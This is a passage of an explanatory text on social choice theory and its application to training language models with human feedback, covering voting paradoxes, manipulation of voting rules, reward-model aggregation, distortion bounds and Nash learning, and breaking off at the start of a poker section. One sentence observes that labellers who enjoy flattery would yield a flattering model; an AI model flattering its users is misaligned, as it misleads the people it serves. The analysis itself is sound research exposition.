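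If the group picks B, three of the five firms would vote to replace it with A. But two firms rank A last, and none ranks B last. If every firm also gains as much by moving from its third choice to its second as from its second to its first, Borda points measure utility and B has the higher welfare. The ballots do not show whether these gains are equal.

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose three firms rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever option wins, two firms prefer the same alternative. Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They give power to whoever sets the agenda, because if the group votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins.

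### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method of combining rankings avoids such trouble. He wanted one that turns individual rankings into a collective ranking, with ties allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- unrestricted domain: the method works for every combination of individual rankings;
- social ordering: the result is always a ranking, never a cycle;
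- weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers *x* to *y*, the group ranks *x* above *y*;
- non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preferences the group always adopts;
- independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks *x* against *y* depends only on how each person ranks *x* against *y*.

With three or more options and a finite number of people, no method meets all five.

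The proof relies on the idea of a decisive group, one whose members determine the collective ranking of any two options whenever they all agree on which is better. Suppose a group prevails on at least one pair, *x* over *y*, when everyone else ranks *y* over *x*. Suppose also that the members rank *x* over *y* over a third option *z*, while everyone else puts *y* above both *x* and *z*. The group prevails on *x* over *y*, and everyone prefers *y* to *z*, so the collective ranking must put *x* above *z*. Everyone else may rank *x* and *z* either way, so by independence the group always prevails on *x* over *z*. Repeating the argument with other pairs shows that the group is decisive.

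A decisive group can be split into two parts whose preferences form a Condorcet cycle with everyone else's. The first part ranks *x*, *y*, *z*; the second ranks *y*, *z*, *x*; and everyone outside the group ranks *z*, *x*, *y*. The whole decisive group prefers *y* to *z*, so the collective ranking puts *y* above *z*. If it also puts *x* above or level with *y*, then *x* is above *z*, which only the first part wanted. If it puts *y* above *x*, only the second part wanted that. Either way, a smaller group has prevailed on one pair against everyone else, and is therefore decisive. The group of all voters is decisive by weak Pareto, so repeatedly splitting it and keeping the decisive part eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

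Pairwise majority voting fails the social ordering condition because it can produce cycles. Weakening the condition so that only strict collective preferences must be transitive gains little. Allan Gibbard showed that the methods that then meet the other conditions give power to an oligarchy in which each member has a veto.

The Borda rule fails Arrow's independence condition. Suppose two of the three firms that favour A move B below C on their ballots. No firm has changed its ranking of A against B, but B's score falls from 7 to 5 and A wins with 6. Critics of the condition think a method should be free to use information about how voters rank C when it compares A with B. Gerry Mackie points to the US presidential election of 2000, in which independence would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to rank Al Gore against George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot. Iain McLean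 defends the condition, arguing that voting rules without it are easy to manipulate.

### Every reasonable rule rewards some lie

The two firms that moved B to last place may have been lying. If so, they still prefer B to C but hid this so that their favourite, A, would win. If only one of them had lied, A and B would have tied at 6 points each, and A would still have won if ties go to A. The two firms that favour B cannot retaliate by raising B or lowering A, because they already rank B first and A last.

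The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that this problem extends beyond the Borda rule. It applies to any voting rule that always returns one winner, does not use chance, accepts every possible ranking and lets each of three or more options win on some set of ballots. If such a rule is strategyproof, it is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

To see why, suppose *x* wins under a strategyproof rule, and one voter then changes its ballot without moving anything from below *x* to above it. Then *x* must still win. Suppose some other option *y* won. If the voter ranked *y* above *x* on its original ballot, it would gain by switching to the new one. If it ranked *y* below *x*, then *y* is below *x* on the new ballot too, and a voter who sincerely held the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one. Both cases contradict strategyproofness.

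Such a rule therefore defines a collective ranking. In this ranking, *x* beats *y* if *x* wins when both are moved to the top of every ballot, with their order on each ballot unchanged. The options below them don't affect which one wins, so the ranking satisfies independence. It also follows unanimous preferences. It never cycles, because if *x* wins when *x*, *y* and *z* fill the top three places on every ballot, it still wins after *y* or *z* moves down, so it beats both. By Arrow's theorem, this ranking has a dictator, whose favourite must win every election.

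Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give several reasons for concern about strategic voting, which some people consider harmless. A popular option can lose because everyone expects it to lose and nobody wants to waste a vote on it. The result then doesn't show how popular the option was, which makes the next decision harder. Well-informed voters gain more influence than the rest, and everyone spends effort on strategy that they could have used elsewhere.

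Equilibrium analysis does little to predict the outcome. If all five firms vote for C under plurality rule, no single firm can change the winner, so this is a Nash equilibrium even though nobody ranks C first. Many such equilibria disappear if we assume that voters slightly prefer to vote honestly when their vote makes no difference.

### The ways out and their price

One way out is to limit the preferences that voters are assumed to have. Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie along a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from its favourite, in either direction. Suppose five firms want speed limits of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 metres per second. The median, 1.2, beats any higher limit by at least three votes to two, because the three firms with the lowest favourites prefer it, and it beats any lower limit in the same way. Choosing the median is also strategyproof.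 If the firm that wants 1.0 reports 0.1 instead, the median stays at 1.2, and if it reports more than 1.2, the median moves further from what it wants.

But requiring single-peaked ballots doesn't make voters' preferences single-peaked. Conitzer and Walsh note that rejecting other ballots merely forces the voters who cast them to misreport their preferences. If the firms also vote on how far apart robots must stay, the options no longer lie on one line, and Condorcet cycles can return.

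The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem as stated doesn't cover rules that choose by lottery, but Gibbard extended it to them in 1977. If voters can have any preferences and no voter can ever raise their expected utility by lying, the rule must be a random mixture of rules in which at most one voter's ballot matters and rules in which at most two options can win. With three or more options, the only such rule that never elects an option when every voter prefers another is to pick a voter at random and elect that voter's favourite. In the five-firm example, this gives A a 60% chance of winning and B a 40% chance. It ignores second choices, so a compromise that everyone ranks second can never win.

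Another possibility is for voters to grade each option from "terrible" to "excellent" and for the group to rank the options by their median grades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this meets versions of all Arrow's conditions when the number of voters is odd. Independence holds because an option's median depends only on its own grades. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem had left out this kind of voting.

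Here are three voters' grades for two options:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | excellent | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable |
| B | good | excellent | poor | good |

B wins, although voters 1 and 3 both prefer A. Voter 1 can make A win by grading B "terrible", which lowers B's median to "poor". Grades therefore avoid Arrow's theorem but do not prevent manipulation. They also help only if voters mean roughly the same thing by "good". Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if voters' standards may differ widely, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies. Similarly, Amartya Sen proved that numerical utilities avoid the impossibility only if one person's utility can be compared with another's.

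None of this covers agents that vote more than once, a particular concern in anonymous online votes. Conitzer proved in 2008 that rules which never reward extra ballots are even more limited than strategyproof ones, and even single-peaked preferences do not allow very appealing rules of this kind.

### Hard to count, hard to cheat

For some attractive rules, even finding the winner is difficult. Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) proposed in 1876 to elect the option that needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring options on the ballots to become a Condorcet winner. John Kemeny's rule selects the ranking that disagrees least with the ballots, counting one disagreement for each pair of options that a ballot orders the other way. In the five-firm example, the ranking A, B, C disagrees with each of the two minority ballots on two pairs, for a total of 4, and no other ranking has a lower total. Both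 rules are NP-hard to compute. The number of rankings to check grows from six with three options to about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ with 20.

In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed using this kind of difficulty as a protection, since it matters less that a rule can be manipulated in principle if voters cannot work out how to manipulate it. They studied a voter who knows all the other ballots and wants to make option *a* win. For many rules, including plurality and Borda, a simple method is enough. The voter puts *a* first, then fills each next place with any option that can go there without overtaking *a*. If at some point no option fits, no ballot will make *a* win.

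This method fails for some other rules. Under single transferable vote (STV), the option with the fewest first places drops out, its ballots move to their next choice, and the process repeats. Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that manipulating STV is NP-hard even for one voter, because a ballot affects which option drops out and therefore every later round. Manipulating the Borda rule is easy for one voter but NP-hard for two who coordinate.

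When votes have different weights, as in shareholder meetings, manipulation can be hard to compute with only three options. Suppose the option with the least total weight of last-place votes wins. A already has 9 units against it, B and C have none, and four manipulators who want A to win have weights of 8, 6, 4 and 2. They need to put at least 10 units against each of B and C, so they must split their 20 units exactly in half, for instance as 8 + 2 and 6 + 4. Finding an equal split is a well-known NP-complete problem for long lists of large numbers, but it is easy when the weights are small.

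These results concern the worst case, and most of the later evidence suggests that typical cases are much easier:

- With a fixed number of options, one voter has a fixed number of ballots to try. Five options allow only 120.
- Toby Walsh found in 2010 that an algorithm for manipulating STV often worked quickly even with hundreds of options.
- For coalitions under the Borda rule, a fast method needs at most one more manipulator than the smallest coalition that could succeed.
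- Lirong Xia and Conitzer proved in 2008 that, for a very large class of rules and under some assumptions about how votes vary, the size of the coalition largely settles the matter. With $n$ voters, a coalition that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$ almost never has the power to change the result, and one that grows faster almost always does.

Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz went further in 2012. They showed that, unless a rule is close to a non-manipulable one, the share of random profiles that some voter can manipulate shrinks no faster than polynomially as the numbers of voters and options grow, so manipulable profiles do not become exponentially rare. But real ballots are not random, and most of this research assumes the manipulator knows all the other votes. In practice, not knowing how others will vote may hinder manipulators more than the computation does, and better polling or prediction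 would reduce that uncertainty.

### Votes as evidence

So far there has been no correct answer for the group to find. When there is one, such as whether an aisle is blocked, votes are estimates, and the aim is to combine them accurately. Condorcet's jury theorem covers this case. If 11 voters are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, a majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{11-k} \approx 0.75.$$

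If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as a single voter.

Most groups are somewhere in between. Suppose the voters judge independently on half of all questions and copy one shared source on the other half, and the source is also right 60% of the time. Eleven voters are then right about 68% of the time. A larger group does better, but no group can exceed 80%.

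Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the jury theorem's two premises, independence and competence, are hard to satisfy together. Voters who share evidence tend to err together. Considering only cases with the same shared evidence may restore independence, but when that evidence is misleading, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, so the competence premise fails. They conclude that larger groups can still be considered more reliable, but that the claim that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified premises. Correlated errors are also the main worry when the voters are copies of similar language models.

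Weighting votes by reliability can be more accurate than counting them equally. For independent voters with known reliability $p$, the most accurate weights are proportional to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A voter who is right 80% of the time then outweighs three voters together who are each right 60% of the time.

### Linked questions

Groups often have to answer several connected questions, and majority voting can make their answers contradict each other. Suppose three inspectors agree that a lift will fail if and only if both its load is too heavy and its cable is worn.

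| | Load too heavy? | Cable worn? | Will it fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Inspector 2 | yes | no | no |
| Inspector 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each inspector is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. In 1986, Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this problem in courts with several judges.

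If the inspectors voted only on the premises and derived the conclusion from them, they would conclude that the lift will fail, although two of the three think it won't. Inspector 2 could then change the conclusion by falsely denying that the load is too heavy. If they voted only on the conclusion, they would have an answer but no agreed reason for it. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that for linked questions like these, no procedure always gives complete and consistent answers while counting every voter equally and deciding every question by the same rule from the votes on that question alone. The last requirement plays a role similar to Arrow's independence condition.

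### How much welfare can a vote lose?

In 2006, Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed a measure, called distortion, for quantifying how bad the best available voting rule is. Impossibility theorems do not quantify this. The measure applies when voters have utilities but report only rankings. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest welfare any option could provide to the welfare of the option the rule picks.

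This requires a common scale, usually set by making each voter's utilities add up to 1. If the group in the five-firm example picks A, the worst case is that the three firms that rank A first are almost indifferent, giving each option about 1/3, while the other two care only about B. B's welfare is then about 3 and A's is about 1, a ratio of 3. If the group picks B, the worst case is that A's three supporters care only about A and the other two firms are almost indifferent. A's welfare is then about $\frac{11}{3}$ and B's is about $\frac{2}{3}$, a ratio of 5.5. A is therefore the safer choice, even though B would be better if the gaps were equal.

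With $m$ options and $n$ voters, the plurality winner is the favourite of at least $n/m$ voters, each of whom gives it a utility of at least $1/m$. Its welfare is therefore at least $n/m^2$, and no option's welfare can exceed $n$, so the distortion is at most $m^2$. No deterministic rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Randomized rules can reduce distortion to about $\sqrt{m}$, which is also optimal up to a constant factor. Moses Charikar, Prasanna Ramakrishnan and Kangning Wang explain the proof in SIGecom Exchanges.

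It starts from a zero-sum game in which a defender picks a committee of $k$ options and an attacker picks one option. The attacker's payoff is the share of voters who prefer that option to every member of the committee. If the defender knew the attacker's mixed strategy, it could draw $k$ options from that strategy. The attacker's option would then be one of $k+1$ draws, each equally likely to be a voter's favourite, so the attacker's expected payoff would be at most $1/(k+1)$. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the defender has a mixed strategy that guarantees this bound even without knowing the attacker's strategy. This mixed strategy is a stable lottery over committees. For $k = 1$ it is a maximal lottery, which researchers have also proposed for training language models.

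The voting rule tosses a coin. On heads, it picks one of the $m$ options uniformly at random. On tails, it draws a committee of about $\sqrt{m}$ options from the stable lottery and picks one member at random. Nearly all voters like some committee member at least as much as the best option, so a random member provides almost $1/\sqrt{m}$ of the best option's welfare, and the random pick on heads makes up the shortfall. With 100 options, the distortion is at most 20, compared with a bound of 10,000 for plurality.

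The bounds are much lower if voters and options are points in a space, such as a political spectrum, and each voter prefers closer options. The aim is then to minimise the average distance between the voters and the chosen option. Suppose one voter prefers *a* and another prefers *b*. If the first is halfway between the options and the second is exactly at *b*, then *a* is three times as far from the voters on average as *b*. The same votes could come from positions that make *b* three times as far as *a*, so no deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 3. Some deterministic rules achieve 3 for any number of options, and a Condorcet winner never exceeds it. Until 2024, no known lottery beat 3. A mixture of a maximal lottery and another random rule now achieves 2.753, and no rule can guarantee a ratio below 2.112.

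Stable lotteries also lead to results about choices that don't involve chance. When there is a Condorcet cycle, a group might accept a short list of options instead of one winner, provided no majority prefers the same outside option to everything on the list. In the three-firm cycle, A and B are enough because only one firm prefers C to both. In 2015, researchers conjectured that the list would have to get longer as the number of options grew, but 15 options are always enough.

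To prove this, take a stable lottery over committees of 15. For any option *a*, the chance that a random voter prefers *a* to every member of a random committee is at most 1/16. Some committee in the lottery must also rank above the bottom quarter of the lottery for at least three-quarters of voters. If half of all voters preferred *a* to every member of that committee, at least a quarter of all voters would both prefer *a* to the committee and rank the committee above the bottom quarter. Each of them would prefer *a* to more than a quarter of the lottery, so the overall chance would exceed $\frac14 \times \frac14 = \frac{1}{16}$, a contradiction. Haoyu Song, Thanh Nguyen and Young-San Lin reduce the committee size to five with a proof based on market equilibrium. Some elections need three, and nobody yet knows whether any need four or five.

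## Theory: training a model on many people's preferences as a vote

Companies that train language models also turn many people's preferences into one decision, although the people concerned may not think of themselves as voters. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. A language model writes several answers to each prompt. Labellers, who are often paid contractors, see two answers at a time and choose the one they prefer.
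2. The developer fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score, to these choices.
3. The developer trains the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of different answers have changed.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common shortcut, skips the separate reward model but has the same optimum in theory.

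Step 2 usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a person prefers answer $y$ to answer $z$ with probability $\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Two answers with equal rewards are each preferred half the time, and an answer whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred 73% of the time. The model treats all labellers as one person who makes random mistakes. When labellers disagree because they want different things, fitting the model still produces a single set of rewards, which combines their conflicting preferences by a rule that nobody chose.

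### Rewards follow the Borda rule

That rule turns out to be an old one. Suppose that each answer to a prompt can have any reward, and that there are enough comparisons to know the share $P(y \succ z)$ of people who prefer $y$ to $z$. The developer picks the rewards that make the observed choices most likely. At the best fit, no small change in $r(y)$ improves the likelihood, and setting the derivative to zero gives

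$$\operatorname*{average}_z\, \sigma(r(y)-r(z)) = \operatorname*{average}_z\, P(y \succ z) \quad \text{for every answer } y.$$

Here $z$ is a random answer from the pool that labellers compare, and an answer ties with itself. The right side is the share of comparisons that $y$ wins, which is its Borda score rescaled. The left side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking players in tournaments.

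*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which people rank colours in the same pattern as the five firms' vote on traffic rules. Two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green, so red narrowly wins on Borda points. With green's reward set at 0, the Bradley–Terry fit gives red about 1.55 and blue about 1.24. These rewards imply that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do. The error arises because everyone prefers red to green, while only 60% prefer blue to green. Without the penalty in step 3, training would make the model always answer "red", although blue is the first choice of three of the five people.

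Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that a narrower majority strongly supports. Critics object that this rewards bland answers.

Small decisions about data can change the voting rule. Many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Fitting rewards to those labels ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win, which puts blue first. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that RLHF does respect majorities under mild assumptions. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), this result assumes that a single person labels each comparison. Each "majority" in the data is then one person's choice, so respecting it guarantees little about the wider population.

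### Paraphrases can change the winner

An answer's reward depends on which answers it is compared with, so adding near-duplicates can change the ranking. Language models produce many near-duplicates because they often express the same answer in different words.

Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 75% prefer B to C. A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 57.5%, so A has the highest reward. Now add a paraphrase of C that does as well as C against A and B. A still wins 60%, but B's average rises to 63.3%, so B now has the highest reward even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

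In 2025, Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang proposed fixing this by weighting each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. C and its paraphrase then split the weight that C had alone, and A ranks first again. They proved that with this weighting and a small penalty on large rewards, adding a near-duplicate barely changes the rewards, as long as people's preferences vary smoothly between similar answers. Someone still has to decide how to measure similarity, and some measures treat two medical answers as close even when they differ only in the word "not".

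### Rewards that contradict everyone

The Borda rule never ranks *y* below *z* when everyone prefers *y* to *z*. Real reward models can, because they calculate all scores from one set of parameters and so cannot set each answer's score independently. The shared parameters also let them score answers that nobody has compared.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a reward can then contradict a unanimous preference, even with complete data and a perfect fit. They studied linear rewards, which are weighted sums of an answer's features, and their counterexample has six answers. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, offer a simpler case with one labeller, three answers and a limit on the size of the weights. Here is a version with numbers, in which the labeller's utility is half the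 first feature plus the second:

| Answer | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Labeller's utility | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| *b* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *c* | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The squares of the two weights must add up to 1. The best fit puts nearly all the weight on feature 1, because the model then assigns a high probability to *a* beating both other answers. The small difference between *b* and *c* hardly affects the fit, so the model ranks those two in the wrong order. With several labellers, no explicit limit is needed, because their disagreements penalise large differences in reward, which restricts the weights in a similar way.

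More flexible reward models do not necessarily solve this. Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. Changing the data is more promising. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards satisfy unanimity if the differences between compared answers all have the same length and point equally often in every direction of the feature space. A developer could try to approximate this condition by choosing or reweighting comparisons. Even when the condition holds exactly, the reward can contradict majority preferences.

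Large groups of labellers are rarely unanimous, so the failure matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in methods that train a model on a constitution. An answer could then receive a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

### What comparisons cannot show

If one person compared the same two options many times, the results would show how strongly that person preferred one of them, because a strong preference produces more consistent choices than a weak one. Pooling comparisons from many people loses this information.

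Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(y)-u(z)))$. The number $\eta$ measures how closely choices follow utilities. At $\eta = 4.6$, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 still picks the worse one 1% of the time.

Now suppose that 19% of people value answer *a* at 1 and all other answers at 0, while the other 81% value *a* at 0 and all other answers at 0.1. The first group picks *a* over a rival 99% of the time and the second group 39%, so *a* wins 50% of comparisons overall. The other answers also split evenly against each other, so the developer cannot tell *a* from the rest, however much data they collect. But *a* has an average utility of 0.19, about 2.3 times that of any other answer. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, yet it moves a person's choices only about four times as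 far from an even split.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, used this kind of example to prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

when each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers. This is close to $\eta/2$ for large $\eta$, and equals 2.34 at $\eta = 4.6$. Asking for a little more can help. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per person are enough, under some conditions, to work out how preferences vary across the population. The time a labeller takes to choose may also indicate how strong the preference is.

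### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A single set of rewards also cannot represent a Condorcet cycle. Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 65% prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry fit gives B and C equal rewards, even though 60% of people prefer B to C.

A maximal lottery chooses an answer at random, with probabilities such that no other answer or lottery would beat it on average. To find it, use each pair's margin, the share of people who prefer one answer minus the share who prefer the other. The margins here are 0.1 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 0.3 for C over A. Each answer must only break even against the lottery:

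$$0.1\,p_B = 0.3\,p_C, \qquad 0.2\,p_C = 0.1\,p_A, \qquad 0.3\,p_A = 0.2\,p_B.$$

So B is three times as likely as C, and A is twice as likely as C. The lottery picks A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, even if the other answers form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) treats a Condorcet winner with a cycle among the other answers as a separate case, because no reward can reproduce all the majorities even though there is a clear winner.

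Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues presented in 2024, applies the same idea to a language model. Two policies each write an answer, and a policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. This payoff is half the margin plus 1/2, so with a fixed list of answers and no penalty for moving away from the original model, the equilibrium policy is the maximal lottery. With open-ended text, the list is far too long for a linear program, so developers use self-play, training the model against copies or past versions of itself to approach the equilibrium.

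Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. Let $W$ be average utility, $\pi$ the equilibrium policy and $\pi^*$ the policy with the highest welfare. The curve $\sigma$ is steepest in the middle, with slope 1/4, and its average slope between 0 and $\eta$ is $\ell = (\sigma(\eta)-\frac12)/\eta$. It follows that

$$P(\pi \succ \pi^*) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\big[\tfrac14 W(\pi) - \ell\, W(\pi^*)\big].$$

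An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent, including $\pi^*$, so the left side cannot be negative. Therefore $W(\pi^*)/W(\pi)$ is at most $1/(4\ell)$, which equals the lower bound above. The proof also works if training must keep the model close to the original, provided $\pi^*$ is subject to the same limit.

### How much welfare RLHF loses

RLHF without such a limit picks the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues showed that its distortion is at least about $\eta$ when $\eta$ is large, and at most of order $\eta^2$. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) nearly closed this gap by lowering the upper bound to about $\eta$.

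| Method, with no limit on how far the model moves | Guarantee for large $\eta$ | At $\eta = 4.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | $\eta/2$ | 2.34 |
| RLHF, 2025 bound | $\eta^2/4$ | 5.5 |
| RLHF, 2026 bound | $\eta$ | 4.7 |

These numbers are much better than the classical ones. If voters always rank options exactly by utility, the Borda rule has unbounded distortion and does worse than plurality. With noisy choices, Borda does better than plurality, because a nearly indifferent voter splits almost evenly between two options and so has little effect on the totals. Plurality's distortion under the noisy model can grow with the number of options or exponentially with $\eta$.

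Limiting how far the model can move may cause much larger losses. Here is an example like the one Gölz and colleagues use, again with $\eta = 4.6$:

| Answer | Utility to 96% of people | Utility to 4% | Average utility | Share who prefer it to *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 4.4% |
| *b* | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| *c* | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | – |

Suppose *c* makes up 99% of the answers that labellers see, but the original model almost never writes it. The rewards of *a* and *b* then depend almost entirely on how often people prefer each to *c*, so *b* gets the higher reward. The limit prevents training from making *c* common, so training mostly shifts the model from *a* to *b* and loses nearly four-fifths of the achievable welfare. Nash learning would favour *a*, which 69% of people prefer to *b*. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's loss in such cases can grow exponentially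 with $\eta$.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) traced this exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers labellers compare and the answers the original model writes. If both sets of answers have the same distribution, RLHF with capped rewards has a distortion of order $\eta$, which is within a constant factor of the best possible. If they differ, the distortion in a representative case is about $\eta B$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequencies in the two sets. They conclude that RLHF is a decent method for average welfare unless the mismatch is extreme.

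The two papers don't contradict each other, because the pessimistic theorem covers the worst possible mismatch, while the optimistic one gives a guarantee that weakens as the mismatch grows. A developer can reduce the mismatch by asking labellers to compare answers from the model that is about to be trained. But both results assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Gölz and colleagues also analyse one prompt at a time and let every answer have its own reward, so their bounds do not cover errors caused by shared parameters.

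High average welfare can also leave a large minority with nothing. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, both RLHF and Nash learning without a penalty always give the first (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*). Picking a random person's favourite would be proportional, but the number of people who favour each answer cannot be determined from pairwise comparisons. For example, every pair splits evenly if half the population ranks A, B, C and half ranks C, B, A, but also if half ranks B, A, C and half ranks C, A, B. B is nobody's favourite in the first population and half the people's favourite in the second. Kim and colleagues work out which shares are consistent with the data and choose a policy that gives every group's favourite at least some probability in proportion to its share.

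### Labellers who misreport

Labellers who care about the outcome can manipulate RLHF much as voters manipulate the Borda rule. For instance, a labeller who wants blue to win can falsely claim to prefer green to red. When labellers split 51–49 on a prompt, a few false labels could change every answer the model gives to it. Kim and colleagues' method does not remove the incentive to lie, but it limits how much probability a group can gain for its favourite by lying. The limit depends on the group's share of the population.

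*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) identifies rules that remove the incentive to misreport preferences. It assumes that a model chooses between two options in each case, that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the options' features, and that utilities add up across cases. Each person reports their weights, and the system uses them only to work out which option that person would choose in each case. A majority vote then decides the case. Exaggerating has no effect, and a false report can only switch some of a person's votes to the option they like less. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out because each vote has only two options and preferences about one case do not depend on the others.

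The rule is strategyproof because it ignores how much people care, so it can favour a majority's slight interest over a minority's strong one. It also assumes that the system knows each person's weights once they report them honestly. Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues study the earlier stage, in which labellers distort noisy comparisons. They propose estimating each labeller's weights separately and taking a median, which removes nearly all the benefit of lying.

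### Are preferences the right input?

In a 2024 position paper, Conitzer and colleagues argued that social choice should guide how developers handle disagreement in human feedback. The strongest reason is that a developer who pools comparisons is already using a voting rule, and may not know which one. Researchers applying the theory have also identified specific faults and remedies for some of them.

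It is less clear how far the classical theorems apply to RLHF. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, caution that RLHF differs from an election in ways that affect what the theorems mean for it. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a reward model has to score new answers to new prompts on behalf of users who never labelled anything. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Amartya Sen's theorem that a voting rule that accepts all preferences and follows unanimous ones can protect the individual rights of at most one person, which is an argument against putting everything to a vote. Personalised models can leave some choices to each user, but Halpern and colleagues note that they may narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views.

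A deeper objection is that preferences are the wrong starting point. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that RLHF forces incompatible values into one signal, and that facts about what people prefer do not establish what a model ought to do. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role and negotiated by the people affected. If labellers enjoy flattery, a voting rule that reflects their preferences more accurately will still produce a model that flatters. A better voting rule also cannot correct for an unrepresentative group of labellers, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats as the central welfare question.

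The objection is convincing about what to ask people, but developers still have to combine the answers. People who negotiate standards will disagree about them, and about which should prevail when two conflict. A developer could ask labellers which answer better meets an agreed standard, instead of which they like more. Their judgements would then be more like evidence than expressions of taste, and accuracy would matter more than satisfying the average labeller. But fitting one Bradley–Terry reward to those judgements would still rank the answers by Borda score if each answer's score could be set independently.

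## Experiments with agents trained to play games

Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that two-player poker has an optimal strategy, but almost 90 years passed before a program could beat the best professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of the game. That form has about $10^{161}$ decision points, far too many to solve with linear programming. The programs that succeeded learned through self-play. Most strong poker programs use counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007.

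### How a program learns to bluff

Kuhn poker is small enough to show how CFR works. *Stable-Predictive Optimistic Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) sets out the rules. Two players each put one chip in the pot and get one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. Player 1 either checks, which adds nothing, or bets one more chip. After a bet, player 2 must either fold and lose the pot or call by matching the bet. After a check, player 2 may check or bet, and player 1 must answer a bet by folding or calling. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The winner gains 2 chips after a call and 1 otherwise.

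A player knows only its own card and the betting so far. Each such situation is an information set, and each player has six of them. CFR keeps separate regrets for every information set and repeats these steps:

1. Both players start by choosing every action with equal probability.
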